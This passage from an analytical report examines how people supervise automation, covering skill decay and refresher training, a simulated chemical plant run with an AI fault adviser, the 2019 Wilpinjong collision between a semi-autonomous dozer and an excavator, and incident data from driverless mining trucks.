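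Practice worked best overall, though the differences between refreshers were not always statistically significant. On the branching procedure, students who had done a single test run produced more gas on average than those who had practised, but the difference could have been due to chance. The benefit of practice was clearer in the number of mistakes. Students who had practised made 26% to 35% of the possible mistakes, depending on the procedure, compared with 53% to 67% in the groups without a refresher.

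The comparison does not fully explain why practice worked. The practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once, so the number of repetitions may have mattered more than the manual or the pressure of being tested. The reason hardly matters to an employer with half an hour available for training, but it would matter to someone designing a shorter refresher.

Almost nobody in the symbolic rehearsal group produced any gas in the branching procedure. This should worry a manufacturer that offers an annual online quiz as refresher training. But students who had trained for two hours are not typical of all employees. A review by Kluge and three colleagues, summarised by Ruhr University Bochum (2022), found that even small measures, such as watching a video, can help people recall a skill. People with less experience benefited more from practical exercises than from going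 over the material mentally. An experienced forklift driver might therefore need only a video before driving by remote control again, while someone who has never driven a truck would need time at the controls.

Bainbridge had suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Kluge's experiments test a known procedure and provide little evidence about how well people retain general strategies.

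Some researchers have begun testing refreshers in workplaces. *What should I do now?* describes two field studies in the chemical industry, which has no common standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. One used virtual reality to refresh the emergency skills of 24 trainee technicians, and the other used a game at work to train 45 people in teamwork. Both kinds of training showed potential to counteract skill decay. The studies were small, so they are better evidence that such training is practical than of how much skill it preserves.

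Another study looked at students whose simulated plant ran under advanced process control, software that continually adjusts a plant's settings. A speaker in the Chemical Processing podcast *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* reported that the students' skills declined but eventually levelled off. Based on earlier comparisons of students and operators, the speaker expected plant operators to perform better than the students but to show a similar pattern of decline. That expectation is central to the dispute over all of these experiments.

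### From the laboratory to the control room

The most direct challenge came from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), in which licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. Computer support for the procedures ranged from none to a high degree of automation.

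According to the 2014 meta-analysis, more automation should have reduced the crews' workload, situation awareness and ability to deal with failures. Instead, their situation awareness improved, and automation had no measurable effect on workload or on performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning advised practitioners to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

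In their reply in the same issue, Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation had never failed. A valve in the plant had failed, while the computer system continued to work. One would expect working automation to help people deal with a broken valve, or at least not to make things worse. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

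They had doubts about the measurements too. In the test of situation awareness, operators had to say which plant parameters were important, but an operator could know that a valve's position mattered without knowing whether the valve was open or closed. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have been too small to detect a real effect. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved as automation increased, as the meta-analysis would predict.

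The objection about what failed matters most for supervised machines. If an autonomous forklift develops a hydraulic leak while its software works normally, its supervisor is in a similar position to the nuclear crews, and more automation may well help. If the forklift's detector misses a person, the automation itself has failed, and Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment gives no evidence that more automation would help. Their result is still evidence against the idea that automation always leaves people less able to deal with trouble.

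Wickens and colleagues accepted that few studies had tested real operators in complex settings, and said it was an open question whether the trade-off applies there. Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical. Replying to another critic, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and behave too unpredictably for anyone to deduce from laboratory data how people will perform. They would rather derive design principles from observations of complex workplaces. This approach suits a nuclear plant better than a new type of forklift, whose manufacturer has to choose a design before there is a workplace to observe. The two sides were still arguing in 2024, partly about what should count as an automation failure.

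Other research on realistic tasks is also more favourable to automation than the early experiments. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues studied several levels of automation in a complex control environment. As the level rose, people reported less workload, both in normal operation and during disruptions, and they performed most consistently at the highest level. A medium level provided much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost.

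Partly automated cars are a closer comparison for machines that sense with AI, since the driver supervises software that interprets the road. Studies of these drivers also disagree, which is why Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. In some studies, automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while in others the workload was similar to that of manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. A driver who looks away can still feel the car brake or swerve, but a supervisor at a desk cannot feel the machine move.

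Whether a laboratory result applies to a given job probably depends on which limit it concerns. The vigilance experiments apply least where alerts have replaced continuous watching, so a manufacturer with good alerts need not worry much about whether its supervisor can watch a screen for two hours. But when a truck's software wrongly treats its path as clear, no alert comes and someone still has to notice. Mackworth's and Parasuraman's results both suggest that this person will often miss the error.

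The results on late takeovers are most relevant to machines that cannot stop safely, or whose stopping causes problems elsewhere. A supervisor has time to build up situation awareness when a forklift stops in an empty aisle, but not much when it stops across a fire exit or under a half-placed load.

Skills are likely to fade more slowly in experienced operators than in students who trained for two hours, so the 65% loss is not a suitable figure for a risk assessment. The general pattern is less doubtful, because people in any job forget what they don't use. But experiments with today's experts may understate the long-term problem, because people who learned a job before it was automated still have the skills that Bainbridge said automated plants relied on. Their replacements may never have driven a forklift or run a plant by hand, and in that respect they will be more like the students.

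## Control-room operators with an AI adviser

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin had people run a simulated chemical plant. The task was more realistic than those in most automation experiments, although most of the operators were students. Some participants had an AI adviser that detected faults and recommended actions but could not carry them out, so they had to judge its advice while running the plant.

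A chemical plant as a whole is generally not "machinery" in EU law, although its pumps and compressors are. The experiments therefore show something about what people can do but don't settle what the law requires of a manufacturer.

### The plant and the four groups

The simulated plant produces 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. It has 80 alarms, and operators control it through screens that show its six sections. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four groups of operators. The first had unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had the AI adviser.

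The 92 volunteers were mainly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. They trained for an hour and then dealt with three faults, which took up to 18 minutes each:

- In scenario 1, the automatic pressure control in the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure falls. The operator has to set the nitrogen valve by hand before air enters the tank and creates a flammable mixture.
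- In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply fails, so adjusting its valve does not help. The operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
- In scenario 3, the control of the cooling water fails, and so does the manual override. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to repair it, and keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute. Meanwhile, alarms keep coming from other parts of the plant.

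### How the adviser works

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built the adviser mainly around an influence diagram, which they derived largely from the plant's physical equations. The diagram uses probabilities to link variables such as nitrogen flow, tank pressure and possible faults. It also includes the actions open to the operator and the cost of each outcome, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion.

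The adviser first looks for readings that do not fit together. It multiplies the probabilities of the individual readings, divides the result by the probability of seeing them all at once, and takes the logarithm. A positive result indicates a conflict. Suppose automatic control is on 90% of the time and nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time, but both are true only 1% of the time. The product of the separate probabilities is 9%, nine times the joint probability, so the logarithm is positive.

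The adviser then tests whether a fault would explain the conflict. Suppose a valve failure has a probability of 1%, and all three things occur together 0.9% of the time. The product is now 0.09%, a tenth of the joint probability, so the logarithm of their ratio is negative and the adviser reports a valve failure.

The adviser predicts the state of the plant for each of the next ten minutes. It calculates the expected value of each action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, and it recommends the actions with the highest totals. In scenario 1, it recommends that the operator turn off automatic control and set the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

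Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, narrows this range to a single number. The researchers trained a neural network on the simulator and rewarded it for keeping the plant close to its target values. In scenario 1, the network's suggested value is 5.6 cubic metres an hour. The operator sees this number only if it falls within the influence diagram's range, and otherwise sees just the range. This is a sensible precaution, because engineers can inspect the diagram's workings much more easily than the network's.

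Mietkiewicz and colleagues found it infeasible to model the whole plant for scenario 3, so they built a smaller model for that fault. The adviser was therefore designed for the faults on which they tested it. Its first suggestion did not always work, but they never tested an adviser that kept recommending the wrong valve. As in Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear simulator, the plant failed while the operator's computer support kept working.

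### Faster reactions, but no clear reduction in errors

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared people who had the adviser with people who had the same ranked alarms and on-screen procedures without it. The table shows the average time participants took to switch the failed control from automatic to manual, based on 21 people in each group.

| | Without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
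| Scenario 2 | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Scenario 3 | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The differences in the first two scenarios were statistically significant, but the one in scenario 3 was not. In scenario 2, people with the adviser also switched to the backup supply sooner, after 155 seconds on average, compared with 361 for those without it.

Some of this advantage probably came from earlier warning. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that the adviser identified the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm. No group received an early warning without advice, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the advice. A manufacturer might achieve much of the improvement with a more sensitive alarm, which would be far simpler to build and test.

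Despite faster reactions, adding the adviser did not significantly change the error rate in any scenario, though it made the consequences less severe in scenario 2. Amazu and colleagues counted an error in scenarios 1 and 2 if the tank pressure had not begun to recover by the end or the plant had shut down, and in scenario 3 if the reactor triggered its highest temperature alarm.

In scenario 3, ranking the alarms was the only change that significantly reduced errors. This result came from one of 31 statistical tests comparing the first two groups, so another experiment should check it. But it is plausible, since operators facing a flood of alarms first have to know which ones matter.

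The 2025 paper also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. One was a Bayesian network, which links variables by probabilities as the adviser does, and the other was a logistic regression, which adds up the variables' weighted effects. Both models gave every group a chance of 94% or more in scenario 1, but their estimates for scenario 3 differed.

| Support | Scenario 2, network | Scenario 2, regression | Scenario 3, network | Scenario 3, regression |
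|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| The same, plus the adviser | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

The network showed people with ranked alarms and paper procedures doing best in scenario 3 and the adviser making results slightly worse, whereas the regression showed each addition helping. The regression seems to treat the group number as a quantity from one to four, which pushes its estimates steadily in one direction across the groups, so it could hardly have shown the second group doing best. The network does not have this limitation, but with only about 20 people per group, its ranking is also weak evidence.

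In scenario 3, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report an average "response time" of 680 seconds with the adviser and 788 without it, and describe the shorter times as better. The 2025 paper defines response time in this scenario as how long the operator kept the reactor temperature under control, so a longer time is better. If the earlier paper used the same definition, the adviser group did worse, although the difference was not significant.

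### Workload

Participants rated their workload after each scenario on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Mietkiewicz and colleagues state in their abstract that the adviser can reduce workload, but they found no significant difference in the overall score. Only frustration was lower with the adviser. This was one of seven comparisons, and the difference would not remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

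The adviser group also had somewhat lower heart rates, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The researchers had usable data from only 31 people and did not adjust for individual differences, so this is weak evidence about stress.

Abbas and colleagues reported that operators with the adviser had a lower average workload across the scenarios. But during the flood of alarms, their workload rose and their accuracy fell. Following precise advice takes attention, which is scarce when the reactor temperature keeps changing and other alarms are sounding.

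### Did the adviser reduce situation awareness?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that people with the adviser had less situation awareness, while the abstract of Abbas and colleagues' paper reports an increase. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, since both list 23 people without the adviser and 25 with it, the same plant and faults, and the same two measures of awareness. Different participants or scenarios are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

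The second paper's abstract and conclusion report a gain in awareness, but its results and discussion report that the adviser group scored lower. An earlier version, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), contains the same contradiction. The claimed gain may come from a different finding, that awareness was higher among people who acknowledged the adviser's suggestions more often or found them easier to understand. This comparison between individuals does not show that the adviser increased anyone's awareness, because people who understood the plant better may have found the advice easier to follow.

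The evidence for a loss of awareness depends on the measure. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant group difference on any of the ten items of SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own understanding and attention after a scenario. They also used SPAM, in which an observer asks questions while the scenario is running. The adviser group scored significantly lower on SPAM for monitoring, for intervention and overall, but not for planning.

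Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* that observers asked the two groups different questions. They began by asking people without the adviser which alarm to check first, and why, while they asked people with it, "What is the AI decision support system about?" The second question also differed. Most participants got their first question around the sixth minute, but the adviser group could get it as early as the second minute, when they had had less time to understand the situation.

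The third question, which was the same for everyone, asked what participants expected to change in the plant after their action, and why. If the intervention score comes from this question, as the order suggests, then differences in wording cannot explain the whole loss. The adviser group did worse when asked to predict the effects of their own actions, as one would expect of people following instructions they had not worked out for themselves.

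The experiment gives moderate support for a loss of awareness and no real support for a gain. In a better test, both groups would answer identical questions about the plant at the same stage of the fault.

### Which behaviour predicted success

A plant's control system already records what its operators do. Amazu and colleagues used these records to see which behaviour predicted a correct response to an alarm, without requiring operators to wear eye trackers or other sensors. They combined data from all four groups, 87 people in total.

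The number of alarms and the scenario were the strongest predictors in both models. The risk of error was higher when there were more alarms and lower when people opened more plant displays. Response time also helped to predict the result, but its meaning varied between scenarios. The number of alarms that people acknowledged was useful only in the Bayesian network.

The adviser's clearest benefit was faster reactions, but reaction time did not help predict success in either final model. An operator can switch to manual control within a minute and then choose the wrong setting, or choose the right one and abandon it too soon.

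The number of alarms may be less useful as an early warning than it looks, because alarms multiply after an operator has made a mistake. In scenario 3, an error was defined as a high-temperature alarm. A system that relies on the total number of alarms at the end of a scenario may predict failure too late to help.

The Bayesian network was correct in 89.5% of cases but missed 22% of the errors. A model that always predicted success would have been correct in about 72% of cases, the share that were successes.

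When the researchers added questionnaire results to the regression, participants who rated their awareness higher on SART made far fewer errors. But they filled in the questionnaire after the scenario, when many probably knew how it had ended. The regression did not select SPAM, the measure on which the adviser group had scored lower. The adviser group may therefore have lost awareness without this causing many errors in these short scenarios.

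Abbas and colleagues tried to predict operator failure while a scenario was still running. They trained a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of data, on plant readings, alarms and operator actions. During the alarm flood, it identified operators who would fail with 95.8% accuracy, often well before they failed. They suggest that such a system could alert a supervisor or take over with the operator's consent. Researchers would first have to show that it works for experienced operators and for faults absent from its training data.

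### The skills the tasks required

Operators needed to judge which alarms mattered. In the group with unranked alarms, some people followed the wrong procedure and looked for the right one only after the first had failed. Ranking the alarms helped, but not enough in scenario 3. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but Amazu and colleagues (2024) observed that none did so exclusively. Operators probably have to practise ignoring less urgent alarms, because an instruction alone did not stop these participants from responding to them.

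They also had to diagnose the cause. In scenario 2, the nitrogen flow could be low because the automatic control had failed or because the supply had. The adviser first diagnosed a control failure and corrected this after about ten seconds, when the flow had still not recovered. An operator without the adviser has to reason the same way, so they need to know how quickly the flow should respond. Some participants gave up on the right action because they saw no effect. The written procedures contributed to this by sometimes omitting how long to wait.

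Checking the adviser's advice against plant data was difficult. Many participants in the adviser group preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the adviser only when time was short. Some tried to follow both, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the adviser. To tell which instructions suit the plant's current state, an operator has to check whether the flow, pressure or temperature is changing as the advice implies, because comparing the two sets of instructions is not enough. Based on the 2024 observations, the researchers recommended feedback on whether an action is working, which would make this check easier.

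Trust in the adviser did not reliably predict whether people used its advice. One participant with above-average industry experience relied on the procedures, ignored the adviser and failed, but gave the adviser a high trust rating. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this person believed the advice would have worked. A manufacturer that only asks operators whether they trust a system could therefore miss that they do not use it.

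Operators must also be able to act without the adviser, for example when a fault is outside its model. The researchers recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and ask for suggestions only when they need them. This should preserve skill and awareness, but it would lose some of the speed that was the adviser's main advantage. As a compromise, the adviser could show the early warning immediately but hold back its recommended action until the operator has attempted a diagnosis, at least when the plant can safely wait.

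The experiments did not test this skill in people who had come to depend on the adviser. Participants used it for less than an hour, and nobody switched it off halfway through a fault. An operator who has followed its recommendations for a year may have forgotten how to find the right nitrogen setting alone, and could be less likely to notice a wrong recommendation because of automation bias.

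## A supervised bulldozer hits an excavator, Wilpinjong 2019

On 27 May 2019, a bulldozer with nobody on board reversed into a manned excavator at Wilpinjong, an open-cut coal mine in New South Wales, Australia. A person in a control station was supervising the bulldozer but did not see the excavator in its way. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

The fullest account is the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019). The regulator, which enforces safety law in the state's mines, had found no material breach of that law and investigated to learn from the collision, not to prosecute. Its team included representatives of the workers and of Peabody Energy, which owns the mine. The team relied heavily on an analysis that the mine itself had started, with an independent facilitator. This reliance could have favoured the mine, but several findings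 are critical of it.

### One person, four bulldozers

Wilpinjong uses bulldozers, or dozers, to push away the rock and soil above the coal. Each dozer works in a lane called a slot, where it pushes material forward, reverses to the back and starts again. In May 2019 the semi-autonomous area was about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide, with 30 slots. Behind the slots, a manned excavator had to keep a strip of ground clear along the foot of the highwall, the steep face at the edge of the workings. This regularly brought it close to where the dozers reversed. Normally the excavator worked in one half of the area and the dozers in the other, and then they swapped.

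The mine began with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015, had three by 2017 and added a fourth in 2018. One supervisor could run all four from a trailer fitted with copies of a dozer's controls and several monitors. The supervisor assigned a dozer to a slot, planned its pushes and drove the first one by remote control to record the terrain. The dozer then repeated the job by itself for up to 12 passes and would not continue until the supervisor reconnected to it. If a pass took three minutes, a dozer could work for 36 minutes without anyone having to look at it.

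Each dozer had four cameras, one facing backwards and three facing forwards. The main screen showed all four views from the dozer the supervisor had selected. A small side panel showed two views from each of the other dozers.

The system was programmed automation guided by satellite positioning and did not use machine learning. The mining contractor Thiess, which runs the same system at a mine in Queensland, praises the machine because it "follows exactly the design that you've given it". At Wilpinjong, that meant a dozer would reverse to its programmed position even if something was in the way, unless the system had the obstacle's position. It had positions only for machines that carried compatible equipment.

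Newer machines are meant to sense more. In January 2026, Caterpillar (2026), which made the dozers at Wilpinjong, announced autonomous construction machines, including dozers, that combine machine learning with cameras, radar and laser scanners. Such a dozer might well have detected the excavator. If it had not, its supervisor would have been in much the same position as the one at Wilpinjong.

The area also had two virtual boundaries. The outer one raised an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it, and the inner one stopped any semi-autonomous dozer that started to leave. Neither could keep a dozer away from an excavator working inside both.

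### The shift up to 1:40 pm

| Time | Excavator | Dozers and control station |
|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | The operator sees a windrow, a long heap of earth, between the strip and slot 16, and starts work in the north | A trainee runs three dozers under an experienced trainer; the fourth is under maintenance |
| About 10:30 | A production supervisor sends the excavator to build a bank along the top of the highwall | The production supervisor and a mine examiner inspect the area |
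| About 12:30 | The operator refuels and takes a meal break | By 1:30, there have been at least five remote-control movements, an unusually high number |
| After the break | The operator tells the trainee and trainer about the plan to clear loose rock and then move south | Nobody discusses where each dozer is working |
| 1:30 | The excavator works southwards between the highwall and the windrow | One dozer is in slot 16 and the other two are about 50 metres further south |
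| Just before 1:40 | The excavator passes the end of the windrow and enters slot 16 | The trainee is watching a second dozer, then switches to a third that has stopped, and looks for the fault |
| About 1:40 | The dozer in slot 16 reverses into the back of the excavator | The trainee is still dealing with the third dozer |

The excavator operator thought all the dozers had moved south during the meal break. Heaped earth hid the dozer in slot 16, and the excavator was facing away from it.

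The dozer was reversing at about 7 kilometres an hour, according to *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator*, a preliminary account published by the NSW Resources Regulator in June 2019. The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the foot of the highwall, then kept driving towards its programmed position and hit the excavator several more times. After the dozer's tracks had slipped for five seconds, the control system registered a fault and stopped the machine, about 14 seconds after the first contact.

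The excavator operator tried to radio the control station but was on the wrong channel, and other people were talking. By the time the call got through, the dozer had stopped. The operator had no other way to stop it.

The lack of injuries is poor evidence that the risk was small. The system stopped the dozer because its tracks were slipping, and it could not recognise the collision. An excavator wedged against a rock face was heavy enough to make the tracks slip, but a pickup truck might not have been. Investigators noticed that the excavator's cab was at about the same height as the ripper box, the heavy assembly on the back of the dozer. The mine had previously used larger excavators for this work but considered them less efficient.

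The supervisor was focused on a stationary dozer. The one that hit the excavator gave no alert because it was operating as programmed.

### What more skill could have changed

The conversation after the meal break was the best opportunity to prevent the collision. If the trainee or the trainer had mentioned slot 16, the excavator operator would have known that a dozer was still working in the north. Mentioning it would have taken a few seconds, but somebody had to realise that the excavator operator did not know this.

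The mine also had regional cameras that overlooked the whole area. Its procedures required staff to reset and use them, but nobody had done so. A wide view could have shown the excavator approaching an active slot while there was still time to pause the dozer. This was partly a design problem, because the camera picture shared a screen with the mine's fleet-tracking system and was not always visible even when the cameras were set up correctly.

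Training was inconsistent too. Some workers had not learned the latest procedures for semi-autonomous dozers, and their supervisor had not made sure they completed the required pre-start and inspection forms. Better training might have led someone to reset the cameras or notice the gap in the windrow.

An experienced trainer was in the control station and did not prevent the collision, so the trainee's inexperience does not fully explain it. Thiess reports that its first crew "really struggled" because the job was so different from working in the field. They started with two dozers each and later became comfortable with four. Experience evidently helps people run more machines, but it does not let them examine one dozer's fault and another's rear view at the same time.

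### What the supervisor could not see

No supervisor, however skilled, could have found the excavator on the position display, because the excavator did not carry the positioning and collision-avoidance system that the dozers had. It had a unit for the separate fleet-tracking system, but a damaged sensor on its boom had disabled that unit. The NSW Resources Regulator concluded that neither the dozers' control system nor the supervisor could detect the excavator's location.

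The control station had video from the dozer in slot 16, which complicates this conclusion, as Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*. They argue that the layout did not help the supervisor maintain situation awareness, and that it was "entirely understandable" for someone absorbed in fault-finding on another dozer to miss the danger.

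They also say, correctly, that people are very poor at vigilance tasks. This probably explains little here, because the trainee was busy with another task rather than at the end of a long, quiet watch. The people who missed failures in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues were also busy with other tasks.

The trainee also had very little time. Even if a slot ran the full 135 metres across the area, a dozer reversing at 7 kilometres an hour would cover it in about 70 seconds, and the excavator was in the way for only part of that. During those seconds, the trainee would have had to look at the right small picture, recognise the excavator, select the dozer and stop it. A very alert supervisor might sometimes manage this, but a mine could not depend on it.

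### Moving the protection to the machines

The mine fitted the excavator with a system that shares its position with the dozers, and made several other changes.

| Measure | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity system | Gives an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator and stops the dozer at 20 metres; also stops a dozer if the excavator enters its slot | Working equipment on both machines |
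| Portable stop device | Stops every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres | Any worker who sees a danger |
| Dedicated overview screen | Shows the regional aerial camera without sharing the display | The supervisor |
| Separation rule | Keeps manned machines at least two slots from an active slot | Operators and the supervisor |
| Interchange point on the access ramp | Prompts the supervisor and equipment operators to talk whenever someone enters or leaves | Operators and the supervisor |

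The system measures both distances from the excavator's centre of rotation. At 7 kilometres an hour, a dozer covers the five metres between the alert and the automatic stop in about 2.6 seconds. A supervisor busy with another machine could hardly respond in that time, so almost all the protection comes from the automatic stop.

The portable device still depends on a person to use it, but the person in danger can be the one who does. Its signal reaches every dozer in the area from any point there, because opposite corners are only about 330 metres apart. In the 2019 collision, the device might have shortened the 14 seconds of contact, but it would probably not have prevented the first impact, because the excavator operator did not know the dozer was coming.

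With these systems in place, the mine no longer needed windrows to separate people from dozers. It relied mainly on the proximity and stop systems to manage encounters between semi-autonomous dozers and manned equipment. The supervisor has a better view than before, but failing to look at a side panel should no longer be enough to cause a collision.

The new arrangement also has weaknesses. An excavator whose positioning unit breaks could become invisible again, so the mine added the new systems to the checks staff carry out before operating the control room. The proximity system also has a 30-second override for recovering a dozer that has reached a stop boundary, and somebody has to make sure the way is clear during that time.

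People on foot get less automatic protection than the excavator. In Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous equipment collision*, Peabody says that everyone who enters the area on foot must carry a stop device, but a person who doesn't notice a dozer will not use it. In a shared area like this, the European Machinery Regulation would normally require the machines to detect pedestrians.

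### Were the old procedures good enough?

Arguably, the mine already had adequate rules and may only have needed better discipline. One rule barred manned machines from active slots, and another required a bank of earth between manual and autonomous work. On this view, the collision would not have happened if everyone had followed them. The investigators listed several failures to follow procedure.

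But to obey the first rule, the excavator operator had to know which slots were active, and was mistaken about that. The second rule relied on a bank of earth, which the investigators called an unreliable barrier because the dozers moved so often during the shift. A windrow stood by slot 16 that morning, but by the afternoon it stopped short of the slot. Neither inspections nor supervisors detected the gap. The mine had also not considered whether more dozers, moving more often, required additional controls.

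In its risk assessment, the mine had identified collision avoidance as a possible measure but rejected it as not "reasonably practicable". Peabody had the new systems in use before the regulator published its report in October 2019, about four months after the collision. This casts doubt on the earlier judgement. However, judging what is reasonably practicable means weighing the cost of a measure against the risk, and the collision gave the mine good reason to think the risk was higher than it had assumed.

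The investigators wrote that using "soft procedural controls" in place of hard barriers or engineering "should always be questioned where alternatives are known to exist". European law ranks protective measures in much the same order. The investigators also wanted mines to ask "why not?" when considering a safeguard, instead of asking why they should add it. In the Newcastle Herald's *Reversing unmanned dozer and blind manned excavator in Wilpinjong coal mine crash*, the chief inspector of mines, Garvin Burns, described the engineering measures as "of even more importance" than the findings about poor sight lines and communication.

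The regulator has kept to this position. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline that cites the Wilpinjong investigation, distinguishes proximity detection, which only warns people, from collision avoidance, which acts automatically. It also warns mines against expanding their use of autonomous machines without reassessing the risks. The regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists the critical controls that inspectors assess for preventing collisions with autonomous equipment, and a supervisor's vigilance is not among them. The listed controls are mine layout, the separation of people from vehicles, proximity detection and collision avoidance, suitable autonomous systems, and effective isolation of machines from their energy sources.

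## Control rooms for driverless mining trucks

At Wilpinjong, one person supervised up to four bulldozers. A controller at a mine with driverless haul trucks may supervise 25 of them, on roads where people also drive graders, water carts and pickups. The trucks carry ore and waste rock from the excavators to a crusher or a dump. One Komatsu model carries 290 tonnes at a time, according to Pitts (2026).

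Fleets of driverless mining trucks have grown quickly. GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025) counted 3,832 trucks worldwide in July 2025, including some that were equipped for driverless operation but not yet using it. A year later, GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) reported 3,843 in China alone, using the same kind of count. Research on the people who control the trucks comes mostly from Australia, which had 1,024 trucks in July 2025, according to Mining Technology. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) looked for detailed incident reports internationally for *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* and found them only in Australia.

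### Who does what

A driverless truck steers and brakes by itself, following lanes in a virtual model of the mine. *A Multi-Industry Analysis of Human-Machine Systems* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) nevertheless calls it semi-automated, because people assign its work and help it through situations its designers did not plan for.

The errors in the table all occurred at one Western Australian mine, whose records the same researchers analysed in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022). Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar.

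| | Work | An error at Jimblebar |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | Follows its lane, tracks other equipped vehicles and stops for objects | Slides out of its lane on a wet road, which it cannot see |
| Controller | Assigns trucks, deals with failed assignments and answers the radio | Tips a load by remote command while the crusher's light is red |
| Builder | Keeps the virtual model up to date and takes some of the radio calls | A heap of earth is missing from the model, and a truck reverses into it |
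| Field crews | Mark roads, report conditions, lock areas where people are working and recover stopped trucks | Forget to lock an area, and a truck drives in |

Manned vehicles have to be visible to the system. BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a visit to the driverless zone at the Greater Nammuldi mine. Before the visit, the visitors' vehicle needed high-accuracy satellite positioning, and a controller confirmed by radio that it appeared in the virtual model. A screen in each equipped vehicle shows the trucks' "permission lines", the stretches of road they are about to use. Vehicles without the equipment need an escort.

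The trucks' scanners detect obstacles, but at Jimblebar they could not tell tumbleweed from a road divider, so someone had to decide whether a stopped truck could go on. Pascoe (2023) lists clearing detected objects among the tasks that automation left to people. But trucks at Jimblebar reversed over windrows after someone overrode the detection. The windrows were missing from the model, so the path could appear empty to the technicians. The European Machinery Regulation would not let a remote supervisor override a detection in this way.

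### What a 91% fall can show

Pascoe and colleagues examined 998 truck incidents at Jimblebar from the four years in which the mine changed from manned to driverless trucks. The site's incident rate fell by 91%, from 589 per million hours driven in the 2014 financial year to 51 in 2018.

The rate rose to 858 in 2015 and was still 540 in 2017, so almost all of the improvement came in the final year. The paper also gives an average of 921 incidents per million hours for the whole period, which is higher than the rate in any single year. That is impossible if both calculations use the same incidents and hours, so the 91% is not a reliable measure of the improvement.

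Over the whole period, manned trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about 11% fewer. This is only a rough comparison of drivers with computers, because the incidents were of different kinds. The most common driverless incident, with 190 of 432 cases, was a truck leaving its lane, which a driver on an empty road might never have reported.

The injury figures are more convincing. People were hurt in 136 of the 566 incidents with manned trucks, many through jolts and long hours in the seat. Driverless trucks ran for a similar number of hours, judging by the published rates, and injured three people. One was a technician who put a hand into a rotating laser scanner that looked stationary. Taking the driver out of the cab removed most of the ways a truck can hurt its driver, but people working near the trucks were still at risk.

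Collisions also appear to have fallen, according to company figures. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that Rio Tinto had 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at driverless sites and 2.76 at manned ones. Most of the driverless sites were in Australia, so they may have differed from the manned sites in other ways. BHP reported 75% fewer collisions at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks.

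Incident statistics also depend on how a mine classifies incidents. Pascoe and colleagues found that Jimblebar had recorded many incidents involving driverless trucks as having a "financial" impact instead of a safety one, and the researchers found some of these only after widening their search. A company that searched only its safety records would overstate the benefit of automation.

### Fifty-three incidents

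Driverless trucks fail in new ways, even if they are safer overall. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of driverless truck incidents, dated January 2010 to May 2021, published by the Western Australian regulator. The regulator wrote them to warn the industry, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. Most are also too short to show what the controller was doing at the time.

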